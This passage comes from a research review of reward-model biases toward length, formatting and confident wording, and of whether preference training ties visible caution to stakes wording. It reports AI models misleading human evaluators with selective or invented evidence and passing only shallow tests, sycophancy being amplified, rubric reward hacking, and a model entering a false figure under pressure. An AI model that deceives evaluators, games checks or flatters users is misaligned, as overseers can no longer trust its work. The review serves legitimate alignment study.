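The older model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, and its apparent skill with expanded solutions came from favouring longer answers. The newer models were much better at arithmetic, but their accuracy fell by between 7 and 25 percentage points when the correct solution was wordy, because they scored more of the shorter, incorrect solutions above the longer, correct ones.

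It is reasonable to mark down a 477-word solution to a school problem, but not to score it below a wrong answer. Most readers would find the solution tiresome, and a small model that pads its own work may also have made it confusing.

On a general benchmark, however, the same newer reward models gave higher scores to longer answers, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for the older model. Part of this correlation comes from the prompts, because some call for longer answers and also tend to draw higher scores. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of length, Fein and colleagues used 64 answers to each of several hundred general prompts. The correlation between length and score had an average size of 0.32 across all prompts together, but only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for learned display, because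 training rewards a policy for scoring higher than its other answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, three of the four newer models slightly favoured longer answers, and the Allen Institute's model slightly favoured shorter ones.

A policy's habits therefore depend on which reward model trained it and on the kind of task. A reward for length is a more plausible explanation of tipping effects in assistants from 2023 than in those trained with the newer reward models. No comparable reversal has appeared in how reward models treat structure.

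### Corrections and their costs

One way to correct a reward model is to train it on examples in which the feature does not help. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the result. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature cut average miscalibration from 39.4 to 32.5 percent and the average gap between model and human skew from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. The fact that so few examples changed the models' preferences is also evidence that those preferences came from the training data.

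Miscalibration fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. For length it fell by only 3.4 points, with a margin of error of about 14, although the preference for wordiness itself dropped by 15 points. Noisy human votes would produce this result, because a model can't learn to match random votes. For structure, where the models' preferences were already similar to people's, miscalibration rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent. This increase is within the margin of error, but one would expect an increase from penalising something people like.

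A second correction, from *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, estimates the effect of length by training a small network to predict the reward from an answer's length alone. It then trains the reward model to fit people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. The predicted reward rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened or dipped slightly, so a fixed penalty per word would be too mild for short answers or too harsh for long ones.

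Correcting one of the two reward models in that study lowered its accuracy from 80.7 to 73.6 percent on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer, and raised it from 56.9 to 65.7 percent where they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy was almost unchanged at about 70 percent. A language model trained on the corrected reward model's choices wrote answers about 31 percent shorter than one trained on the original's choices. GPT-4 judged its answers better than those of a common baseline 67 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the model trained on the original's choices.

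Other methods leave the reward model's training alone and change how it computes a score. Fein and colleagues averaged the model's internal activations over wordy solutions and over concise ones, and took the difference as a direction that stands for length. They then removed that direction from each new answer's activations:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

where h is the list of activations for an answer and p is the length direction, scaled to length one. The Allen Institute's model then picked the correct expanded solution 75.5 percent of the time, up from 56.2, and its accuracy at ordinary length stayed at about 82 percent. The older model fell from 83.7 to 46.6 percent, because it had no other skill to fall back on. Average accuracy on a general benchmark slipped from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Among answers to the same general prompt, the average correlation with length fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

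Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) compared three such methods in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. The simplest subtracts one point for every 1,000 characters. Length regression uses answers of similar length to estimate how much of the score is associated with length, then subtracts that amount. Their own method finds the units in the network that track length, bold type, exclamation marks and similar features, and sets those units, fewer than 2 percent of the total, to their typical values.

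Wang and colleagues reweight the training data instead. They estimate how giving each pair of answers more weight would change the reward model's errors on RM-Bench. They then retrain the model, giving more weight to pairs that help when the wrong answer is more elaborate and less to pairs that encourage it to rely on style. The table shows the share of pairs in which each reward model scored the right answer higher. FsfairX is the reward model that Shinoda and colleagues corrected.

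| Reward model and correction | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX, length regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX, fixed units | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, uncorrected | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

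A reward model that ignored style would have about the same accuracy in all three columns, so a fall in the first column is not necessarily a loss. Length regression went too far and left FsfairX with a bias towards plain answers. The method from Shinoda and colleagues, which they present as free of such trade-offs, avoided them for FsfairX by changing almost nothing on this benchmark. It did somewhat better on their second reward model, raising accuracy in the hardest column by about two points. Language models trained on the adjusted scores also won slightly more comparisons in most cases, although their answers stayed about as long, so the method may help with something other than length.

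Reweighting the data produced a gain of 14.2 points in the last column and a loss of 14.0 in the first. But Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the improvement, so the gain on unfamiliar questions could be smaller. Accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by 1.4 points. Correcting for one feature may also shift training pressure to another, such as formatting.

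### When a preference for length is justified

Longer answers often contain more information, and Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that this is mainly why length matters to a judge. In their tests, GPT-4 compared ordinary answers with altered ones and did not reward length alone. Answers repeated three times in a row lost to ordinary ones more often than they won, as did answers full of broad, unrelated detail. Answers to a prompt that asked for thorough coverage beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

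In the same experiments, Hu and colleagues told four models to answer in a detailed, relevant and logical way. This instruction raised the models' average win rates, as judged by GPT-4, by between 16 and 23 percentage points. The extra detail may have been useful, but the win rate doesn't measure whether it was correct. In one comparison, on whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a much longer answer while people preferred the shorter one.

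Wang and colleagues found that correcting for length can reduce accuracy when length helps identify the better answer. RM-Bench includes questions that sound risky but deserve an answer, where the right response is a full reply and the wrong one is often a brief refusal. After reweighting, accuracy on these questions fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent when the full reply was also the more elaborate one. The researchers traced much of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which people had preferred a longer answer to a short refusal because the longer answer helped the user.

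A preference for length or structure is justified if careful readers would share it when the rest of the answer stayed the same. By this test, the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues supports a preference for lists but not for padding or jargon. Length may also be a reasonable clue when a reward model can't judge the content, although it becomes less reliable once a policy learns to add words without content. The preference becomes a bias when it overrides better evidence. The Allen Institute's model identified the correct solution 81 percent of the time at ordinary length, so it had the evidence it needed when it scored so many wrong answers above the expanded ones.

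## Whether expressions of doubt are rewarded or punished

Most of the evidence suggests that preference training penalizes open admissions of doubt, although lists of the habits it rewards often include hedging, which means expressing doubt or qualifying a claim. Reward models usually score "I'm not entirely sure" below a flat statement, even when the statement is wrong. Milder qualifications, such as "usually" or "may", seem to have little effect on scores.

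Suppose a tenant asks how much notice a landlord has to give. Any of these sentences would make the answer look guarded:

- Doubt about a particular claim: "I think it is 30 days, but I'm not certain."
- A general disclaimer: "This is general information and not legal advice."
- Vague wording: "The notice period can depend on a number of factors."

Only the sentence about 30 days shows the tenant which fact to check. The disclaimer fits any answer on the subject, right or wrong, and the vague sentence is hard to prove wrong because it makes almost no specific claim. A reward model may score one of these highly and another poorly. For instance, the preference for vague answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found isn't evidence of how reward models treat an admission of doubt.

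### The preference for confident answers

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a bias against uncertain language in the human choices in RLHF datasets, and attributed trained models' reluctance to express doubt to this bias. It predicted the same problem for other training methods that rely on such choices. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng and colleagues attached confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to answers and found that reward models tended to favour high ratings whatever the quality of the answer. Both studies predate the newer reward models.

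Fein and colleagues tested the five reward models from their length experiment on arithmetic, general knowledge and reasoning questions with known answers. They presented each answer either plainly or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model that can tell correct answers from wrong ones should rank the plain correct answer first, then the hedged correct one, then the hedged wrong one, and the plain wrong one last because it gives the reader no warning.

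The reward models did not follow this order. They scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version only 17 percent of the time, averaged over the reward models and question sets. When the correct answer was hedged, they scored it above a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. On arithmetic, Skywork V2 Llama scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5 percent of the time.

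Accuracy fell by 9.4 points for the 2023 OpenAssistant model and by 22.6 to 30.6 points for the four newer models. Work on length bias evidently did not remove the preference for confidence. However, the older model was already poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had less accuracy to lose.

A reward model that can't check an answer may reasonably penalize doubt, since people who admit to being unsure are probably wrong more often. But these reward models could often judge answers without relying on expressions of doubt. Before any correction, the four newer ones preferred the plain version of a correct answer 97 percent of the time on questions they could otherwise judge, and 88 percent of the time on questions they got wrong.

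Fein and colleagues then removed the direction that represents doubt from the models' activations, as they had done for length. The figures fell to 67 and 40 percent, so the models now favoured doubt on the questions they misjudged, a useful distinction that their general bias against doubt had hidden. Their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1 percent.

One-line answers exaggerate the effect of a hedge because they contain little else to score. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, used pairs of ordinary answers that people had already compared. A language model rewrote each pair to make the better answer less assertive and the worse one more assertive. A stronger model then discarded pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better, leaving 351 pairs.

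Confident wording led seven reward models to reverse between 6.3 and 28.1 percent of the judgments they had originally got right, or 17.6 percent on average. It usually caused fewer reversals than length or attractive formatting, which averaged 24.6 and 36.2 percent under the same procedure.

The measure overstates the effect of tone, because almost any rewording reverses a few close judgments. Across nine such tests combined, Skywork V2 Llama changed from right to wrong 288 times and from wrong to right 243 times. Its 6.3 percent result for assertiveness, the lowest of the seven, may come mostly from rewording rather than tone. The test also changed both answers at once, so it cannot separate a penalty for doubt from a reward for bold claims.

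### Hedge words in longer answers

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, used the assertiveness pairs from Zhou and colleagues to test a method for correcting reward models. The method estimates how strongly scores depend on each of seven features, including confidence and hedging, and then adjusts the part of the model that turns its internal activations into a score. The estimate is

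dependence = |Cov(score, feature)|

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. The vertical bars discard the sign, so a reward model that rewards hedging and one that punishes it equally would receive the same value.

The results also don't show whether doubt was rewarded or punished. Liu and colleagues pooled the assertiveness pairs with six other tests, and their correction raised average accuracy across all seven from 67.0 to 73.9 percent. They also published three examples of the features their method chose to correct in a small Skywork V2 model. Confidence appeared twice among them and hedging did not appear. This is weak evidence that hedging mattered less than confidence to that model's scores.

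Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, did report a direction, although they were studying whether training on harmful advice corrupts reward models and counted hedge words only to check that these did not explain their results. Their test set had 799 pairs of harmful and sound advice on subjects such as medicine, law and home repairs. Across these pairs, the gap between the two scores from Skywork V2 Llama had a rank correlation of 0.07 with the gap in the number of hedge words, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With 799 pairs, that is barely distinguishable from zero.

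The paper gives a correlation of 0.34 between scores and response length on preference pairs. These may not be the same pairs used for the 0.07 figure, so the comparison is only rough.

The 0.07 figure also doesn't measure the effect of adding a hedge to an answer. The reward model scored the sound advice higher in all 799 pairs, by an average of 37 points, and a gap that large could easily hide a small reward or penalty for hedge words. The harmful answers scored lower even though they contained more hedge words, an average of 3.4 compared with 2.6.

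Skywork V2 Llama strongly penalized "I'm not entirely sure" in the tests by Fein and colleagues, but hedge words in advice had almost no measurable effect on its scores. The two results are compatible because a hedge word in advice often describes the world rather than the writer's confidence. "This kind of fever usually passes within three days" is more accurate than the same sentence without "usually", and a reader has no reason to trust it less.

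A preference for hedge words can also arise by accident. Puri and Prakash trained a copy of the reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, labelling the more polite answer as the better one. The polite answers happened to contain 37 percent more hedge words. After training, the correlation between the score gap and the hedge-word gap rose from 0.07 to 0.26, and the copy preferred the harmful advice in 9.5 percent of pairs. Puri and Prakash suggest that the copy's new sensitivity to hedge words may be one reason it preferred harmful advice in those pairs.

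The polite answers were also longer and less specific, so hedge words may not have caused either change. Still, a developer who rewards politeness could end up also rewarding hedging that no rater asked for. This is the most plausible way in these studies that preference training could increase hedging, and it has no obvious connection to stakes.

### Whether a hedge warns of an error

A caveat is more than display if the reader can learn something about the answer from it. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each question appeared once in full and once without a key detail. A question about Geronimo, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers marked the answers and recorded whether each contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

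The models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. Hedges were more than twice as common in wrong answers, but 75.3 percent of wrong answers had no hedge. The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers, of which about 443 would be wrong at the study's overall error rate.

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 109 | 62 | 64% |
| Not hedged | 334 | 495 | 40% |

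Someone who checked only the hedged answers would find 109 errors and miss 334. Hedged answers are wrong 64 percent of the time and unhedged answers 40 percent, against 44 percent for all answers. If someone were shown one wrong and one right answer, picked at random, and guessed from the wording which was wrong, they would succeed about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

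If a model became more accurate without hedging more selectively, its hedges would be a less reliable warning of error. Suppose only 10 percent of answers were wrong and the hedging rates stayed the same. Then four out of five hedged answers would be correct, and readers would soon learn to ignore the hedges.

The incomplete questions gave the models an obvious reason for doubt. The models asked for clarification in 33.7 percent of cases and usually guessed in the rest. Yet they hedged 27.3 percent of their wrong guesses, compared with 22.3 percent of their wrong answers to complete questions. That difference could be due to chance. Only 5.7 percent of the attempted answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

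The measured rate of unhedged errors depends partly on the method. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. They also did not count weaker words such as "likely" and "generally" as hedges. The two raters agreed only moderately when they first scored the wording, but agreed fully after rereading the definitions and scoring it again.

A penalty for doubt during preference training would help explain why the models hedged so few of their errors. So would tests that award points only for correct answers, because a model gets no points for abstaining. Neither explanation involves a reward for doubt. Sadi and colleagues cite the second, but their experiment does not distinguish between the two.

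### Where extra caveats could come from

If stakes wording makes models more guarded, a general reward for doubt is unlikely to be the reason. But even if training penalizes doubt, a model may still express more of it when a prompt mentions stakes, because a link between stakes and doubt in the reference model can remain after preference training, as in the tipping example. If the reference model admits doubt in 20 percent of answers without stakes and 30 percent with them, a one-point penalty with β at 0.5 reduces these shares to about 3 and 5 percent.

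None of these reward-model studies compared scores for the same question with and without a statement of stakes, so they cannot show whether stakes lead reward models to score expressions of doubt higher. Most tested admissions of doubt or an assertive tone, and reward models could score a disclaimer such as "consult a lawyer" differently.

There is some evidence that models add caveats more often when the risk of harm is greater. Sadi and colleagues asked the five models 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. The models included a safety caveat in 90.8 percent of answers when the prompt said nothing about the user, so the subject alone was usually enough to prompt one. The figure was 99.2 percent when the user claimed to be a patient who had just received a prescription, 94.4 percent when the user claimed to be a physician and 89.6 percent when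 the user claimed to be a researcher.

On a separate set of 50 medical questions, answers averaged 188 words when the prompt did not identify the user, and between 259 and 268 words when it introduced the user as a patient, physician or researcher. All three introductions led to longer answers, but only the patient's clearly led to more caveats. Sadi and colleagues do not attribute the extra caveats to the user being a patient, because a new prescription may itself call for caution. On that reading, a sign that somebody could come to harm led to more caveats, while a professional title did not clearly do so.

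The experiment cannot identify the cause of this pattern. It could be safety training, a developer's rule for medical and legal questions, or an ordinary reward model that scores sound advice highly. In one example from Puri and Prakash, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure. The sound answer says that a medical professional needs to see the child that day, while the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush. A reward model that scores the sound answer higher rewards a warning because it is good advice, so a policy trained on such scores could learn to warn people about real dangers without learning to express doubt in general.

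Researchers could separate these sources by adding the same sentence, such as "my job depends on this", to a legal question and to a request for a Python function. A rule for legal questions would add disclaimers only to the legal answer. If training had taught the model to look cautious whenever a prompt mentions stakes, it should also add caveats to the Python answer, even when it had no particular reason to doubt the code.

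## Whether training ties the display of care to mentions of stakes

Experiments since 2023 have shown that when a reward model gives higher scores to long or persuasive answers, preference training can make the trained model produce more of them. None of these experiments shows that the effect is stronger when a prompt mentions stakes, and nobody seems to have published work measuring whether the reward for looking careful is larger after such prompts.

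### How a reward becomes a habit

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced a preference for length throughout RLHF. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: human choices between answers to open questions (WebGPT), votes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and artificial comparisons of chat replies (RLCD). To see how much of the increase in reward came from length, they grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and measured how much the reward had risen within each range.

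| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | Average length before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 tokens | 2.0% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 tokens | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 tokens | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, the data slightly favored longer answers, but the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length, and the answers more than doubled in length. Stack looks less dependent on length partly because its answers started near the length limit and had little room to grow. The method also attributes the effect of any useful content in the longer answers to length, so the last column doesn't show that the added words were worthless.

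Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they came to a target length. On the WebGPT dataset, simulated judges built from OpenAI models preferred the resulting answers to those from the model before RLHF 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent when training used the real reward model. On the other two datasets, the formula did about as well as the reward model. Length alone can't explain these results, although the judges may have favored longer answers. The WebGPT answers from the model trained with the formula averaged only 118 tokens, while the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won just 48 percent of comparisons. Training for length evidently changed the answers in other ways, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

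Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people could still tell right answers from wrong ones after training. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly. Training raised evaluators' approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed.

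The evaluators' error rate on programs also rose, from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. On the passage questions, it rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent with one of the reward models, which is worse than chance. The trained model had learned to defend wrong choices with selective or invented evidence.

The programming result is weaker evidence for a learned display of care than the result on passage questions, because no reward model was involved. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, and it learned to pass that shallow check. For the passage questions, the reward came from models of human judgment, and an argument with supporting evidence is a visible sign of care. The models in both studies are small and old by now, and neither study varied the stakes in its prompts.

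### When developers change the reward

Correcting one habit can strengthen another, as *Reward Bias Substitution* shows with a small Llama model and one of the Skywork V2 reward models. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens and trained the model four times at each setting. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on average, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy.

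The paper suggests that a length penalty discourages hedges because they take up words, and that reward models already favour confident answers. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. A model that writes less may also recall less before answering. Length penalties don't always make models more confident, either. The paper cites an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which training with a length penalty led to over-cautious refusals. A stakes effect could likewise shift from length to other features, so a study that found no effect on length would still have to check confidence, layout and caveats.

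Some developers now replace the learned reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Another 8.6 percent was for checking correctness or things the answer should avoid.

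The trained models wrote much longer answers with more factual claims, including more false ones. In one medical experiment, three leading models rated the trained model's answers better on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but rated the answers it gave before training better on 78.4 percent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

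*Reward Bias Substitution* treats this as the same kind of length growth that learned reward models produce. It reports that, among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the "include this" criteria tended to be longer, while those that met more of the "avoid this" criteria did not. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that the evidence is correlational and that they trained only once per setting.

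Rubrics can also increase hedging, which learned reward models often penalize. During one training run in *QUBRIC* (2026), answers grew 56 percent longer and contained 114 percent more hedging language. If the 114 percent figure counts all hedges, their density rose by about 37 percent, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the increase in hedging.

In *Health-SCORE* (2026), however, training on health rubrics shortened the average answer from 683 to 364 tokens. Length may also be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a rubric-trained model with answers 42 percent shorter scored no better on appropriateness. Training a model to imitate sample answers from the same dataset raised its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 66.3, so the damage came from using the rubric as a reward.

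Training with rubrics can tie caution to stakes unusually directly, because each prompt has its own rubric. The rubric for a question about a child's fever may require advice on when to see a doctor, while one for a trivia question won't. A sentence like "my job depends on this" could have a similar effect if the person or model writing the rubric treats it as part of the task.

Rewards for checkable results can lengthen output even when they don't favour length. A model that tries a second approach or rechecks a step may reach the right answer more often, and training then reinforces the longer working. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites studies in which reasoning grew longer during such training and simple length penalties hurt performance. Reasoning models also express uncertainty more often as they explore alternatives. Some of this is part of solving the problem, though it may look like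 a display of care, and much of it may be in hidden reasoning.

Training can instead shorten responses when extra steps don't increase the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model rewarded only for its final result shortened its responses almost to nothing. With the paper's rubric-based reward and no length penalty, responses grew until training became unstable.

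### What would tie display to stakes

All of these experiments concern how a model answers in general. The formula for ideal preference training shows what else has to be true for stakes to matter. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best policy is

policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where r and β are as before and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

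Suppose that every answer is either diligent, meaning that it shows visible signs of care, or plain. Suppose also that, for a given prompt, all diligent answers earn the same reward and all plain answers earn the same reward. Adding up the probabilities in each group and dividing one total by the other removes Z(x), because it is the same for both:

odds of a diligent answer after training = odds in the reference model · e^(g(x)/β)

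Here g(x) is the reward gap, the reward for a diligent answer minus the reward for a plain one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after training = log-odds in the reference model + g(x)/β

The effect of stakes wording is the difference in log-odds between a prompt with stakes and the same prompt without them. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

effect after training = effect in the reference model + (g_stakes − g_neutral)/β

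If the reward gap is the same for all prompts, as in the earlier tipping example, the last term is zero. Training then makes diligent answers more common for all prompts but doesn't change the effect of stakes wording on their log-odds.

In an invented example, the reference model writes a diligent answer 20 percent of the time after a neutral prompt and 30 percent of the time when the prompt mentions stakes, and β is 0.5. A gap of one point raises the odds of a diligent answer after the neutral prompt from 0.25 to 1.85, or a probability of 65 percent.

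| | Neutral prompt | Prompt with stakes | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 30% | 1.7 |
| Trained, gap of 1 for both prompts | 65% | 76% | 1.7 |
| Trained, gap of 1 for neutral and 1.5 for stakes | 65% | 90% | 4.7 |

The extra half point in the last row is small. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73 percent preference for the diligent answer, and a gap of 1.5 to 82 percent. Even if mentioning stakes made raters favor signs of care by only that much more, training could nearly triple the ratio of the odds.

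Percentages can give a false impression of such a link. Suppose the reference model writes diligent answers 2 percent of the time after neutral prompts and 4 percent after prompts with stakes. With a gap of 1 for both, training raises these figures to 13 and 24 percent. The difference grows from 2 percentage points to about 10, even though the reward does not depend on stakes. Comparisons of a model before and after training should therefore use odds.

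Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the same formula to study a different habit, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. They added wording such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" to factual questions, and had reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it. The answers that agreed had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

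The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the winning answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. So the gap for each kind of prompt predicted the direction of the change, as the formula implies. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't settle the question about stakes, because an answer can look careful after any prompt but can agree with the user only if the user has stated a belief.

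### Where the calculation simplifies

Diligent answers to the same prompt don't all earn the same reward, and Shapira and colleagues also cover this case. They replace e^(g/β) with the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's diligent answers, divided by the same average over its plain answers. The highest-scoring answers dominate these averages. For example, suppose half of the diligent answers earn two points and the other half none, while plain answers always earn none. The average gap is one point, but with β at 0.5 it has the same effect as a uniform gap of about 1.7.

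This allows a stakes effect to grow even if the reward model gives any single answer the same score with or without the stakes wording. Suppose that wording makes the reference model write better diligent answers, so that 80 percent of them earn two points. Training would then multiply the odds ratio by a further 1.6. The higher scores could come from more useful content, which would be better work, or from more headings and assurances, which would be display.

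The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. Caution learned from medical questions could therefore carry over to a coding request, even if the reward for that request is neutral.

Finally, real training may stop far from the ideal solution. Tripling the penalty for diverging from the reference model should reduce the growth in length everywhere. When Singhal and colleagues tried it, the average WebGPT answer fell from 230 tokens to 120, but the average RLCD answer stayed about the same, at 97 tokens compared with 94. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that a larger penalty restored the appropriateness of answers only by preventing the model from learning much.

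### Tests that could settle the question

The most direct test requires no training. A researcher would take a diligent and a plain answer to the same request, and have a reward model score both after a neutral prompt and again after a prompt with stakes. The result is a difference between two gaps:

[r(stakes, diligent) − r(stakes, plain)] − [r(neutral, diligent) − r(neutral, plain)]

A positive result would mean that signs of care raise the reward model's score more when the prompt mentions stakes. The reward model might also score every answer higher after such a prompt, but that increase would cancel out here, as it does in training.

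The closest published experiment changed a demographic detail in the prompt instead of the stakes. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a Skywork V2 reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt described someone as white or male. A constant bonus would cancel out, but the size of this one also depended on which prompt a policy had written the answer for. Answers scored better with their original prompt, which would encourage the policy to treat the two groups differently. Reward models can therefore respond to a detail that leaves the task unchanged, and stakes wording could be another such detail.

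Reward models can also adjust their scoring when a prompt calls for a particular style. *RMGAP* (2026) matched a terse, formal definition of armed robbery with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a request for an explanation to teenagers. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork V2 Qwen model averaged 70.0 percent on tests of this kind. Unlike those prompts, "this is important to my career" doesn't specify what the answer should be like.

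The test needs controls because any added sentence may change the scores. *Poolwise* (2026) describes a protocol that scores each answer under rewordings of its prompt, related tasks, and unrelated prompts of similar length. Stakes wording should change the gap more than a rewording or an added sentence about the weather does. Researchers could run the same test on people. They would need about 360 independent comparisons for each kind of prompt to distinguish a 73 percent preference for the diligent answer from an 82 percent one. Nobody seems to have published this test with stakes wording.

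Researchers could also compare versions of an open model saved before and after preference training. The earlier version should already have gone through imitation training, so that both answer in the same format. Researchers would give each version the same requests with and without stakes and check whether the odds ratio changed. With numbers like those in the invented example, about 200 answers in each of the four conditions would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the larger reward gap.

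*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) made a similar comparison for moral choices. In one scenario, a hospital clerk named Dana has to record an average waiting time of 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. A control version replaced the sentences about the bonus and the jobs with mundane ones.

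After imitation training, pressure already led OLMo-3 to act against its own judgment more often across the scenarios, and the preference stage did not increase this effect. A final stage of reinforcement learning slightly increased the effect when measured in probabilities, but the increase was no longer clear after adjusting for the model's generally more decisive choices. The increase may therefore reflect that decisiveness rather than a stronger response to pressure.

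The result is weak evidence against the idea that preference training creates sensitivity to incentives, at least in this model. But picking an option from a menu is very different from writing a careful-looking answer. The developer's training recipe also made a large difference. Of two assistants built on the same Llama 3.1 base, Meta's made choices under pressure that contradicted its own judgments, while Tülu 3 showed no detectable gap between judgment and choice.

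Developers' training recipes also differ in how they affect layout. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted 28 formatting features in ten essays by the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and five in ten essays by Meta's assistant version. A test on one model family would therefore be weak evidence about the others. In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found few comparable measurements of the newest models' style. No published comparison of this kind seems to have measured how careful responses look when prompts do and don't mention stakes.

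The strongest evidence about cause would come from retraining the same policy with a corrected reward model. According to the formula, removing a general preference for diligent answers should make them rarer after every prompt without changing the odds ratio, while removing only the extra preference under stakes should return the ratio to the reference model's value. To remove only the extra preference, researchers could copy each training comparison, add a stakes sentence to the prompt, and train the reward model to keep the same gap between the two answers' scores. They should do this only where the added sentence doesn't change what a good answer would contain, because otherwise they would also remove a legitimate reason for extra care.

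Retraining experiments on answer length show that the results could be uneven. Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference data so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. On Stack, the average answer shrank from 257 tokens to 148, and simulated judges preferred the new answers 57 percent of the time. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still rose with length almost as strongly as before, and the new answers won only 44 percent of comparisons. On WebGPT, training with the balanced data did not raise the reward.

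A correction can also reduce a bias across all prompts without reducing it among answers to the same prompt, where the preference matters for training. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested a form of length regression that cut the average size of the correlation between length and score to 0.04 across all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) finds what needs correcting in a reward model by generating explanations for its choices and altering the answers to test them. In one older reward model, it identified redundant elaboration and numerical statements of uncertainty as features that a policy could exploit. Further training then made reward models more robust to such cues. None of these corrections targeted a preference that depends on stakes, and none of the retraining experiments varied how stakes were worded.

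## Whether stakes wording makes answers more correct

On tasks with known answers, stakes wording has rarely changed a model's accuracy by more than two or three percentage points. These tasks are a good way to test whether the work itself improves, because headings and assurances can't raise the score. Most of the larger reported gains come from picking the best of many phrases, or from prompts that changed more than the stakes. Some threats have also made models less accurate, mainly where the right response was to say that the answer could not be known.

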